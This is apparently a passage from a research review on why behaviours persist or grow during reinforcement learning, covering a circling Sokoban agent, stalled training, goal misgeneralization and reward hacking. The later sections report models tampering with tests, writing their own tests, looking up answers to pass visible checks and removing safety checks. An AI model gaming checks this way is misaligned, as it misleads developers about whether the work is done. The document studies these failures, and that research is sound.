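If the agent would solve the level half the time without the circle, the circle has to raise its chance to about 57 per cent to be worthwhile. If the agent would solve it only 10 per cent of the time, an increase to 11.3 per cent is enough. If the agent already has a 95 per cent chance, even certain success would not make up for the circle. The same training reward can therefore favour circling in hard levels and discourage it in easy ones.

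The agent does not always pause when it would help. In levels that it solved only when given thinking steps, those steps led it to place the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. Without them, it had apparently pushed the easy boxes first and blocked the last one. *Pacing Outside the Box* suggests that this haste may still be worthwhile under the step penalty, because the agent solves fewer levels but solves them faster. Further training might also have taught the agent to pause in more of these levels, in which case it was both undertrained and making useful detours.

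### Cheaper waiting

The tests with thinking steps don't establish why the agent circles. Training may have reinforced circling because it gives the agent time to compute, or circling may be a side effect of an unsettled plan, with the computation continuing regardless. In either case, the agent would circle when its plan was poor and stop once it had a better one.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested the role of training by retraining agents with an additional action, waiting, that carried a smaller penalty than a move. If agents circle to get more computation, they should switch to waiting when its penalty is smaller. They used three seeds and trained for 800 million steps. The agents waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles stayed roughly constant.

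How strongly this supports the explanation depends on whether the total includes waiting. A waiting step leaves the game in the same state, so it counts as a cycle under the definition in *Pacing Outside the Box*. If the total includes waiting, the agents replaced some of their walking with waiting, as expected. If it covers only walking in circles, the agents waited in addition to circling, and the result is much weaker evidence that waiting substitutes for circling.

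The share of levels solved also fell, from about 70 to about 60 per cent, so lowering the penalty for time did not make the agents better at Sokoban. One possible reason is that the change also encouraged agents to wait in levels they were unlikely to solve, where standing still until time runs out incurs a smaller penalty than moving around. Some of the extra waiting may have reduced penalties without helping the agent plan. Counting waits only at the start of levels that are still solvable would help distinguish this waiting from waiting that helps with planning.

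### How the benefit changed during training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested checkpoints with and without eight thinking steps and plotted the difference in the share of levels solved. Most of the benefit had appeared by 70 million steps, less than 4 per cent of the way through training. It then stabilised on hard levels and slowly declined on medium levels, although an earlier version of the paper describes it as still increasing on hard levels.

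This curve shows how much the agent gains from extra time, not how often it circles. A decline could mean that the agent has become better at the puzzle and needs less computation, in which case circling should become rarer. It could also mean that the agent has learned to circle when it needs time, so a free wait adds less, in which case circling should become more common or better targeted. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that both happened.

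Their appendices report success at several checkpoints but no cycle counts:

| Training steps | Levels solved, same kind as in training | Medium levels solved | Average return on medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | −0.98 |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 2.62 |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 3.40 |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 4.52 |

We therefore know that the agent still circled after 2 billion steps, but not whether it did so more or less often than at 100 million. Its performance on medium levels was still improving in the second half of training, even though the learning rate was falling towards 1 per cent of its initial value. The agent may not have finished learning, and a longer run with a higher learning rate might have changed how much it circled.

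Running the saved checkpoints on one fixed set of levels and counting the cycles would fill this gap. It would be best to count them separately for easy, medium and hard levels, since the reward affects circling differently in each. If circling faded in easy levels but persisted in hard ones, that would fit the computation explanation much better than it would fit a general preference for walking around.

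### Circling that does not help

Some of the circling appears to be accidental, since about a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps. That figure only roughly measures the accidental share, because six steps may not be enough for some levels, and some of the cycles that disappeared may have been dithering.

Results from a smaller network support the idea that some cycles are mistakes. This network had only one layer, which it ran once per step, and it was worse both at planning and at solving levels. Thinking steps removed just over 60 per cent of its early cycles, compared with about 75 per cent for the larger network. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take the lower figure to mean that more of the smaller network's cycles were accidental.

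They also built a level that makes the larger network dither, with one box next to a target and equally good routes to the box from the left and the right. The agent took three steps right, then turned around and went left. When the researchers strengthened the signal for either route in the hidden state at the first step, the agent took that route without turning back. The detour came from indecision between two equal routes, and extra time to search for a solution was of little use in such a simple level.

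The agent also circles after it has made a level unsolvable. Planning can't rescue the level at that point, so this circling needs a different explanation. Every move carries a 0.1 penalty, so once the agent can't place any more boxes either, walking in circles is no worse than anything else it could do, and training doesn't discourage it. An analysis that counted cycles over whole episodes would mix this behaviour with the useful circling at the start. The measured detour rate would also fall as the agent became more competent, simply because fewer levels became unsolvable.

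In rare cases, the agent gets stuck in a loop that does involve boxes. In one level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, pushing one on and then removing it to make room for the other. Each exchange earned 1 and lost 1, while the step penalties added up. The agent repeats this planning failure indefinitely, so the behaviour looks very persistent even though it brings no benefit.

The network doesn't seem to have a separate signal for being in a cycle. A probe trained to detect cycles reached an F1 score of only 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always predicting a cycle. The probe may have missed such a signal, but the result doesn't support the idea that the agent switches into a deliberate "pacing mode". Circling can still be useful without such a mode, because any move gives the network another round of computation.

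### How extra steps build a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of what the network computes during those rounds. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the grid. The researchers identified 59 of these as path channels. High activity at a square in one of these channels typically means that the agent will push a box or walk from that square in a particular direction.

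The network builds a plan in several steps, which overlap in practice:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using weights that pass activity from each square to its neighbours.
3. Where a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and weakens it, so that another path can take over.
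4. If a box could go in several directions from the same square, the strongest one suppresses the others.

Each layer can pass information only one square further at a time, so a long path needs several rounds before its two ends meet. In one enlarged level of 20 by 20 squares, the plan grew by 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. If the agent pushes a box before the ends meet, it may push it the wrong way. Walking in a circle first gives the paths time to connect.

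This explanation requires the network to carry its partial plan from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues tested that by erasing the stored activity in selected channels and letting the network recompute it from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

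Taufeeque and colleagues also examined checkpoints from the training run. The connections that let one direction suppress the others had formed by about 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and only grew stronger afterwards. Most of the benefit of thinking time had appeared by 70 million steps, so it emerged at roughly the same stage as part of the machinery that uses it. Four other training runs with different seeds also produced path channels and the weights that extend them. This makes it more likely that other runs would benefit from extra steps, but they did not count cycles in those runs.

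### A detour without a different objective

The circling agent is highly competent, and its detour survived 2 billion steps of training under a penalty on every move. Together, these facts might suggest that it has a different objective from the intended one. But the circling clusters at the start of levels, when the plan is worst, and mostly stops after a wait. Both patterns would be expected if the agent's goal were to solve the level and the network could compute only a limited amount per step, but not if its goal were to walk in circles. A lasting detour in a competent agent is therefore compatible with the intended objective.

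To reach this conclusion, the researchers had to identify a specific benefit of the detour and supply it another way. Without the thinking steps, they could easily have mistaken the agent for one that enjoys walking. A similar test is harder when nobody can guess what a detour is for, or when its benefit, such as a view of a hidden part of the maze, can't be separated from the movement.

The agent's internal criteria may not match the training reward exactly. The reward favours short solutions because it subtracts 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in the path channels does not reflect the length of a path. The network usually chooses the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner.

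Taufeeque and colleagues checked this in a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. When they set the starting hidden state so that each path was complete except for two squares, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. They call the mismatch with the reward benign because in ordinary levels both paths start from nothing and the agent normally chooses the shorter one.

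## Why can an early habit survive long further training?

The Sokoban agent kept circling largely because circling helped it. Other detours survive long training because learning has stalled, even though they don't help and the reward favours a shorter route. The agent may never try the shorter route, it may have fitted its early experience so closely that later experience barely changes its behaviour, or its network may have lost some of its ability to learn. In each case the detour rate stays flat, as it would if the agent preferred the detour.

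### Too little exploration

Policy-gradient training can only reinforce what the agent tries. If a shortcut requires five unusual turns in a row and the agent makes each with a probability of 1 per cent, it will take the shortcut about once in 10 billion episodes. A run of 1.5 million episodes then has about a 0.015 per cent chance of including the shortcut. If the probability of each turn is 10 per cent, the agent should take the shortcut about 15 times in the same run. A little more randomness at a few junctions can therefore determine whether the agent ever learns the route.

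In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) stalled a language model in this way and then got it to improve. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model puzzles in a programming language it had never seen. Before training, it solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. Training generated 16 attempts per puzzle and, as in Wu and Tang's experiments, scored each relative to the others. When only a complete solution earned a reward, all 16 attempts scored zero, so training had nothing to reinforce and the model did not improve.

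The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they continued training from that point with the all-or-nothing reward, the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Adding earlier successful answers back into training made this rise happen sooner. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never found a complete solution, even with partial credit.

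The all-or-nothing reward was the same before and after the period of partial credit, so the first failure came from the model's attempts rather than from the reward. That case involved a missing skill, but a detour can persist for a similar reason. If an agent takes the detour in 99 per cent of its attempts, all 16 attempts will include it in about 85 per cent of groups. At 99.9 per cent, the figure is over 98 per cent. If all the attempts in such a group earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to training.

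*RLNVR* (2025) describes an extreme case. After about 100 steps of a 347-step run, a language model gave eight identical answers to each prompt, each consisting of a title and a link. The paper suggests that the model had discovered that identical answers are safe. But identical answers produce a zero update, which doesn't reinforce anything, so the answers may simply have converged until there was nothing left to compare. One run can't show how common this is.

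Exploration remains a problem for language models. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), training on a model's own answers mostly reinforces its success on problems it already solves early on, which can reduce the number of problems it can solve. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) notes that current methods can stall on very hard prompts and tries to predict which of them a model can still learn to solve.

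### Overfitting to early experience

An agent may also find useful experience and fail to learn from it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term primacy bias for a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

Many algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Early experience then gets the most use because it is in the buffer longest, and at first the buffer holds few other items. If the agent adds one item per step and samples uniformly, the expected use of an item from step i of a T-step run is proportional to ln(T/i). In a run of a million steps, an item from step 1,000 gets about ten times as much use as one from step 500,000.

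Nikishin and colleagues exaggerated this effect in a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to run. They collected 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times using only those points, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new data points, the agent still had not recovered.

In a second experiment, the agent made nine updates per step from the start and again learned poorly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to a freshly initialised agent with the same settings. This new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the failing agent had collected good enough experience but could not learn from it. The new agent also collected its own experience, which may account for part of its improvement.

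These results are from 2022 and apply most directly to agents with replay buffers. Brown and Young's maze agents, discussed below, used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that trains on each batch of experience several times and then discards it. Early experience can still shape such an agent, because it affects what the agent does next and therefore what it learns from later.

### Loss of plasticity

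Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of a 2024 *Nature* paper by Dohare and colleagues, found that networks trained on a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks could lose much of this ability. Its remedy was to reinitialise selected parts of the network throughout training.

A detour usually persists during training on one task, not thousands. Even then, the agent's data changes as its behaviour changes, so reinforcement learning is never quite like training on a fixed dataset. Plasticity loss may also occur when the data is fixed. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found signs of it in language models after long, ordinary training on unchanging data, without reinforcement learning. Larger models lost plasticity later, but each increase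 in size helped less than the last.

One cause is growth in the parameters. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use the effective learning rate, which compares the size of an update with the size of the parameters θ. For plain gradient descent and for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, respectively, it is

$$h_{\text{eff}} = \frac{h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{\text{eff}} = \frac{h}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

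These formulas are exact for networks whose output stays the same when all the parameters are multiplied by the same number, and approximate for many others. If the parameters grow tenfold, the effective learning rate falls to a hundredth or a tenth of its original value, even though h stays constant. The earlier warning about decaying learning rates therefore also applies to some runs with a constant h.

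*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much earlier training can limit later reinforcement learning in language models. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths examples for either 2 or 32 epochs, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The 32-epoch version had a slightly higher average score before reinforcement learning (10.0 against 9.1) but a lower one afterwards (14.9 against 17.0).

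The extra fine-tuning had also made the model much more certain of each next word, with an average entropy of 0.024 compared with 0.184. It would therefore have explored less, which might explain the smaller gain even if it had lost no plasticity. But its gradients were larger than the other version's and its parameters still moved less, so a lack of training signal can't be the whole explanation.

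Liu and colleagues then averaged the overtrained model's parameters with those of the original model and restored a small share of its neurons to their original values. This lowered the score to 5.4, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.5. The results were less consistent on customer-service tasks, where a second overtrained model finished below its moderately trained counterpart on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but above it on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1).

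### When behaviour changes after a plateau

Behaviour on other levels can still be changing when the training curve is flat. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on algorithmic problems. Performance on unseen examples sometimes rose from chance to perfect long after the networks had fitted their training data, a delayed generalization they called "grokking". Smaller datasets required more training before it happened. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the same delay with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data, so the delay depends on the training setup as well as the task.

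Lyle and colleagues (2025) show that a network can take a long time to generalise, and that raising the learning rate can end the delay. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of the possible pairs. It typically fitted those pairs almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but at a low learning rate it could then spend several hundred thousand steps without generalising to the others. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 made it generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

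For a reinforcement learning agent, the equivalent would be a change in test behaviour long after the training return has levelled off. The jump that Sun and colleagues observed is different because it followed a plateau in the training reward itself. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives similar plateaus and jumps mathematically, again with training reward near zero during the plateau. While the reward is that low, the few successes are mostly lucky guesses, and the model learns little from them. Both papers refer to grokking, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against calling every late improvement grokking.

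Sudden jumps can also come from how success is measured. If an agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, raising its accuracy on each from 80 to 99 per cent raises its success rate from about 1 to 82 per cent. Its accuracy on each choice may have improved steadily while its success rate looked flat.

In extended runs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing. This result comes closer to true delayed generalization. The change could have raised the average training return by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the training curve would have looked flat. But pursuing the dish did lower the return on the rare levels, and ordinary slow learning late in training could explain the change. The evidence for delayed generalization of an agent's goals is therefore weak.

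Delayed generalization, or grokking, may not favour the intended goal either if training never includes a choice between that goal and the early habit. The usual explanation for grokking is that a network slowly replaces memorised answers with a more general rule. In mazes where keys are scarce, "collect every key" is also a general rule, and it could be easier to learn than "collect keys only while they are useful". An agent that settles on that rule late in training might collect more surplus keys than before.

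A researcher therefore can't use a plateau to decide when to stop training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and performing well on tests as separate events, and finds that the delay depends on several properties of the network and data. A researcher can't work out which of these events has yet to happen from the length of the plateau alone. It is safer to decide in advance how long to extend training and report that the detour lasted at least that long.

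### Preferences left over from an earlier goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that a preference can outlast the training that produced it. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each earlier step gave a reward of −0.1.

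They trained 12 agents on one goal each, for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different second goal. This gave 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12. To measure preferences, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

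An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a much stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than an agent trained only on the cross. Brown and Young found the same pattern when they averaged over all the two-stage agents. Each combination of goals had only one random seed, so the experiment can't show how much an individual result depends on luck. The averages are more reliable because they combine many pairs of goals.

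The second stage trained agents on a different goal, so it was not simply longer training. In the main analysis, each training maze contained only the current goal, so an agent learning to reach red crosses never had to choose between a red cross and a blue diamond. This training did nothing to discourage its old preference, which could survive without any failure of learning.

Brown and Young's mathematical model makes the same prediction. It gives each feature a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises v until it reaches a target, 1/τ, where τ represents how imperfectly the agent pursues its goal. In a simplified version of the model, all features start at zero and learning about one doesn't affect the others. Each feature of the current goal then changes by

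$$\Delta w = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v\right)$$

and the values of all other features stay the same. The fitted τ is about 0.7, so the target is about 1.4. Training on a blue diamond gives "blue" and "diamond" a value of 0.7 each. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" 0.7 each, but does not lower the first two.

If the second goal is a red diamond instead, it already has a value of 0.7 when the second stage begins. It needs only another 0.7, so "red" gains 0.35, half of what it would gain in a new agent, while "diamond" rises to 1.05. Brown and Young also observed that shared features became stronger and agents learned less about the new ones. An early habit that already earns most of the reward can therefore reduce the pressure to learn anything else.

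The first goal doesn't seem to persist mainly because it was learned first. Brown and Young fitted several versions of their model to 298 agents, including some whose training mazes also contained a distractor object. The full model had an average prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 0.204 for one that used only the last stage. The content of an agent's training therefore mattered much more than its order, which doesn't fit a strong primacy bias. Order did matter, however, when the two goals shared a feature.

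Brown and Young suggest that far longer training might weaken old preferences, but they did not test this. Continuing the second stage with the old goal present as a distractor would be a more direct test. Each four-step visit to the old goal would add 0.4 in penalties and delay the reward. If the preference faded, it had probably survived only because earlier training never penalised it.

### Tests for stalled training

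To show that training has stalled, a researcher first needs a better policy to compare the agent with. In a maze, she can compute a shorter route and check that it earns more under the training reward. She can then intervene in one copy of the agent and continue another unchanged for the same number of steps. Four interventions target different causes:

| Intervention | Likely cause if the detour disappears and return rises |
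|---|---|
| Raise the learning rate again | Updates had become too small to change the habit |
| Reset part of the network and keep the stored experience | The old parameters were preventing further learning |
| Train a fresh network on the same experience | The experience was sufficient, but the old network couldn't learn from it |
| Demonstrate the shorter route, then return to ordinary training | The agent had not explored enough to find or repeat the route |

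Raising the learning rate has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. Lyle and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered it for agents playing Atari games. Some agents improved, but others became unstable, especially when they were updated at every step instead of every fourth. The researchers got more consistent gains when they stopped the cycles after 40 million frames and continued at a low rate. If raising the rate doesn't help, training may therefore still have stalled, since the new rate may have been too low to help or high enough to cause damage.

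Resets have been studied for longer. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reinitialised all or part of an agent's networks but kept its replay buffer. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the average score rose from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another, with ten seeds per task. The confidence intervals overlapped for the first algorithm but not the second. In a task where the original agent already did well, performance dropped after each reset and soon recovered, with no major gain. The researcher can therefore learn little from the detour rate immediately after a reset, and should wait until the agent has regained its competence.

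Training a fresh network only on the old agent's recorded experience can help separate poor learning from poor exploration. If the network learns the shorter route, the recording must have contained enough information to learn it. If it fails, the shorter route may be missing from the recording, although learning from a fixed recording is also difficult in itself. PPO normally discards its experience, so the researcher must set up recording before the run begins.

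She can supply the missing experience directly by adding some demonstration episodes that use the shorter route, or by starting the agent partway along it, and then remove this help. By the earlier formula, if demonstrations bring the detour rate down from 99.9 to 50 per cent, the agent needs only about a tenth as many updates to reach 1 per cent.

The agent has to keep taking the shorter route after the demonstrations end, because until then it may only be imitating them. If it does so under the ordinary reward and earns more than the unchanged copy, the detour had persisted because of a failure of learning. If it goes back to the detour, the detour may have a benefit that the researcher overlooked, as circling did in Sokoban, or the demonstrations may have been too brief.

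The higher return matters because a reset or a fresh start can also remove a detour that training never penalised, since the new network may happen to learn a different habit that earns the same reward. The researcher should also repeat the test in the mazes where she first saw the odd behaviour. For example, after demonstrations, an agent that collects keys might learn to open chests along the way in its training mazes but still gather surplus keys in mazes with many keys. Stalled training would then explain why it put off opening chests, but not why it collects keys it can't use.

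## What does it show if the behaviour grows stronger?

Suppose the key collector fetches surplus keys in 20 per cent of key-rich mazes after 50 million steps, 45 per cent after 100 million and 70 per cent after 200 million. If the detours came from undertraining, more of the same training should make them rarer. A rising detour rate therefore counts against undertraining, but how strongly depends on whether the agent could take the detours earlier and whether training rewards them.

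The formula for the training pressure against a detour supports the same conclusion, except early in training, when a detour can grow as long as it yields a higher return than the agent's average behaviour. If a detour keeps growing after the agent's return has come close to the best achievable, something other than undertraining must explain it.

### Better planning towards the wrong goal

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a detour can grow without any change in what the agent pursues. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts which state will follow an action and one that predicts how much reward a state brings. Better predictions of the next state should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can increase goal misgeneralization,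 because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

A key collector that plans in this way might value every key equally, whether or not a closed chest still needs it. Suppose a surplus key lies ten moves away, and the agent reaches it only if it predicts all ten moves correctly. If each prediction has a 0.8 probability of being right, the agent gets the key in about 11 per cent of attempts. At 0.99, it gets the key in about 90 per cent. The agent valued keys just as much at the start, but poor planning hid the preference.

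Ngo and colleagues offer this as an aid to intuition, not as an experimental result. It applies most directly to agents with separate parts for their predictions and their goal. In an agent with a single network, the same updates can both improve planning and change the goal, so the deviation won't necessarily grow with skill.

### When skill alone raises the detour rate

An agent can't detour to fetch a surplus key on purpose until it can find a route and follow it without getting stuck. A rising detour rate may therefore show only that the agent has learned to navigate.

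Undertraining can also cause an early rise in the behaviour, which is the main reason for caution. The agent may learn how to reach objects before it learns which ones are worth reaching. Its detour rate would then rise and later fall, and a researcher who stopped at the peak would wrongly conclude that the agent had settled on a different objective.

To separate skill from preference, the researcher can test each checkpoint in pairs of mazes with the same layout. In one maze of each pair the agent still needs the key, and in the other it doesn't. The table gives invented results for an early checkpoint and two possible later ones:

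| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint A | Later checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key when it is useful | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| Fetches the key when it is surplus | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| Surplus rate divided by useful rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

The detour rate more than doubles in both cases. Checkpoint A treats useful and surplus keys almost exactly as the early checkpoint did, so the rise comes from greater skill, and training has not taught the agent to distinguish the two. Checkpoint B has begun to treat them differently. If that trend continues, the detour should eventually fade, despite the rise so far.

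An agent that wanders at random at early checkpoints will pick up some keys by accident, so the researcher needs a random agent's pickup rate as a baseline. She can also start the agent one step from a surplus key, where even a clumsy agent could take it. If the early checkpoint already takes the key nearly every time, the agent had the preference before it could act on it from a distance.

### Growth under a correct reward

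In Keys and Chests, a detour to collect surplus keys brings no reward. The agent's tendency to make this detour can still grow in key-rich mazes, because the training mazes reward it for getting better at fetching keys and that skill carries over. We expect this growth to level off once the agent fetches keys about as well as it can.

The growth can also be temporary. The tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues describe had a correct reward and at first cut down trees faster and faster, but more of the same training taught it restraint. Its growing skill created the situations that corrected it. The key collector isn't corrected this way, because getting better at fetching keys never puts surplus keys into a training maze.

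If the choice does arise often in training and the detour still grows, the researcher has probably misjudged how the detour affects the reward. Either the detour helps with the intended task, as circling does in Sokoban, or the reward function favours something the designers do not want. She can distinguish these cases by plotting the training reward alongside a separate measure of the intended outcome. Both should rise if the detour is useful, but if the reward is misspecified, the training reward rises while the intended outcome stagnates or falls.

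### Rewards that pay for the deviation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) recorded both of these measures in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of reward hacking. They trained agents in four simulators on a flawed reward, which they call the proxy, and scored them on the true reward. Five of their nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and four of those did so abruptly.

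| Simulator | Proxies that lowered the true reward | Proxies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes; average speed in place of commuting time; speed measured only near a merge (all abrupt) | Too small a penalty for acceleration |
| Pandemic policy | No weight on political cost (abrupt) | Too little weight on health |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of the cost of treatment (not abrupt) | None |
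| Riverraid, an Atari game | None | Too little weight on smooth movement; a penalty for shooting |

Most of this evidence compares networks of different sizes, not stages of one run. In the traffic simulator, some agents were rewarded for the average speed of all cars instead of short commutes. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped those cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. Average speed went up, but so did the average commute, because the stopped cars never arrived. Pan and colleagues trained these agents separately, and the sudden change occurred between one network size and the next, so it doesn't show that a single agent would change suddenly during training.

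Pan and colleagues' one result on the length of training comes from Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane along a river. The true reward favoured staying alive and flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Further training raised both rewards at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. In their overview of all nine proxies, they list what appears to be the same proxy as harmless. The two results are consistent if the overview covers only network size, since a larger network and a longer run need not have the same effect.

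The four harmless proxies show that a flawed reward doesn't always lead to growing deviation. When shooting was penalised, agents with larger networks typically steered better, shot less and survived much longer, so they scored more points in the game. Even with this penalty, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

These results are from 2022, and the agents learned in simulators from a reward that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A more recent experiment with a language model isolates the effect of the reward by keeping the model and tasks the same. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The copy trained with a weak grader, which overlooked tampering with the tests, cheated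 about 80 per cent of the time by the end of training. The copy trained with a stricter grader hardly ever tried to cheat.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often, at successive training steps, the model confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have, and how often it removed safety checks to make a system more efficient. Both behaviours became more common under the weak grader and less common under the strict one. More training therefore strengthened or weakened the same behaviours, depending on what else the reward encouraged. The comparison involves only one run for each grader, so luck may account for some of the difference.

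### When reward hacking takes over

If the reward favours a behaviour, the earlier formula applies in reverse, so an initially rare behaviour stays rare for a long time and then quickly becomes dominant. A sudden rise therefore doesn't prove that the agent has just acquired a new goal or found a new trick.

According to this formula, a detour that starts at 1 per cent should reach 50 per cent more than nine times as fast as one that starts at 0.1 per cent, if everything else is equal. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the initial rate is a poor guide in practice, because everything else is rarely equal. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using two sizes of the language model Qwen3 and 33 training recipes. Each recipe specified the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

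In most runs, a loophole let the model write its own tests. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own, so a successful hack earned as much as a correct solution. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset than models that had hardly hacked. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers. Onset tended to come earlier when easy problems were presented first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with hacks. That matches what Wu and Tang found when they varied the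 difficulty of their problems.

Generating more answers per problem could also bring onset forward. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the better chance of finding a rare hack, and the advantage formula from Wu and Tang's experiments gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a hack has a small probability p, and all the other answers in a group of n fail in the same way. The group contains a hack with a probability of about np. When it does, the hack has an advantage of √(n − 1), and its effect on the update is that advantage divided by n. The expected push towards hacking is therefore

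$$np \times \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n} = p\sqrt{n-1}$$

Increasing the number of answers per problem from 16 to 64 roughly doubles how strongly training reinforces hacks while they are rare, because the square root of one less than the number of answers rises from 3.9 to 7.9.

Onset also varied widely between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, changing only the random seed. They then repeatedly split each set of ten in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The prediction was off by 23.5 per cent on average, and the error for individual recipes ranged from zero to 44.5 per cent.

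The zero comes from the recipe with the lowest learning rate, and it probably doesn't mean that the timing was perfectly repeatable. When a run never reaches onset, the researchers record its final step instead, so if none of those runs reached onset, they would all have the same recorded value. Leaving that recipe out raises the average error to about 27 per cent. If a behaviour takes over at step 100 in one setup and step 125 in another, with five runs of each, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

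*SimHack* describes a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking for a new training recipe. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for the eight recipes with an average error of 11.3 per cent, less than half the error from five real runs. They then used it to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6 per cent later on average with these orderings than with four ordinary ones. The problems and the loophole stayed the same, so a late onset, or none by the end of a run, is weak evidence that a model has no tendency to hack.

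### Why stronger models can show smaller gaps

If hacking tends to grow with training, one might expect the most capable models to hack the most. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report the opposite pattern among coding agents. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see one set of tests, which check individual features. It never sees the other set, which checks whether the features work together as the task description requires. The measure of reward hacking is the gap between the two pass rates:

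$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did better on the hidden tests. The gap between their visible and hidden results was therefore smaller, though even the strongest models had one.

This doesn't contradict the runs in which hacking grew. Models differ in training data, architecture and developer, and comparing them can't show how any one of them changed during training. Suppose training raises a weak model's hacking rate from 40 to 50 per cent and a strong model's from 10 to 20 per cent. Hacking grows in both runs, but the stronger model hacks less throughout.

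The gap also combines hacking with inability. When every model passes almost all the visible tests, the gap is close to the failure rate on the hidden ones. One agent in *SpecBench* produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests, which is clearly a hack. But an agent that tries to build a real database and can't get its parts to work together would also have a large gap. Stronger models may have smaller gaps mainly because they are better programmers, regardless of how inclined they are to cheat.

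Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often did worse on the true reward, but they trained each network on the flawed reward. Zhao and colleagues tested finished models. The two comparisons are quite different because a larger network can become better at exploiting a reward during training, while a stronger finished model can be better at doing what the task description asks.

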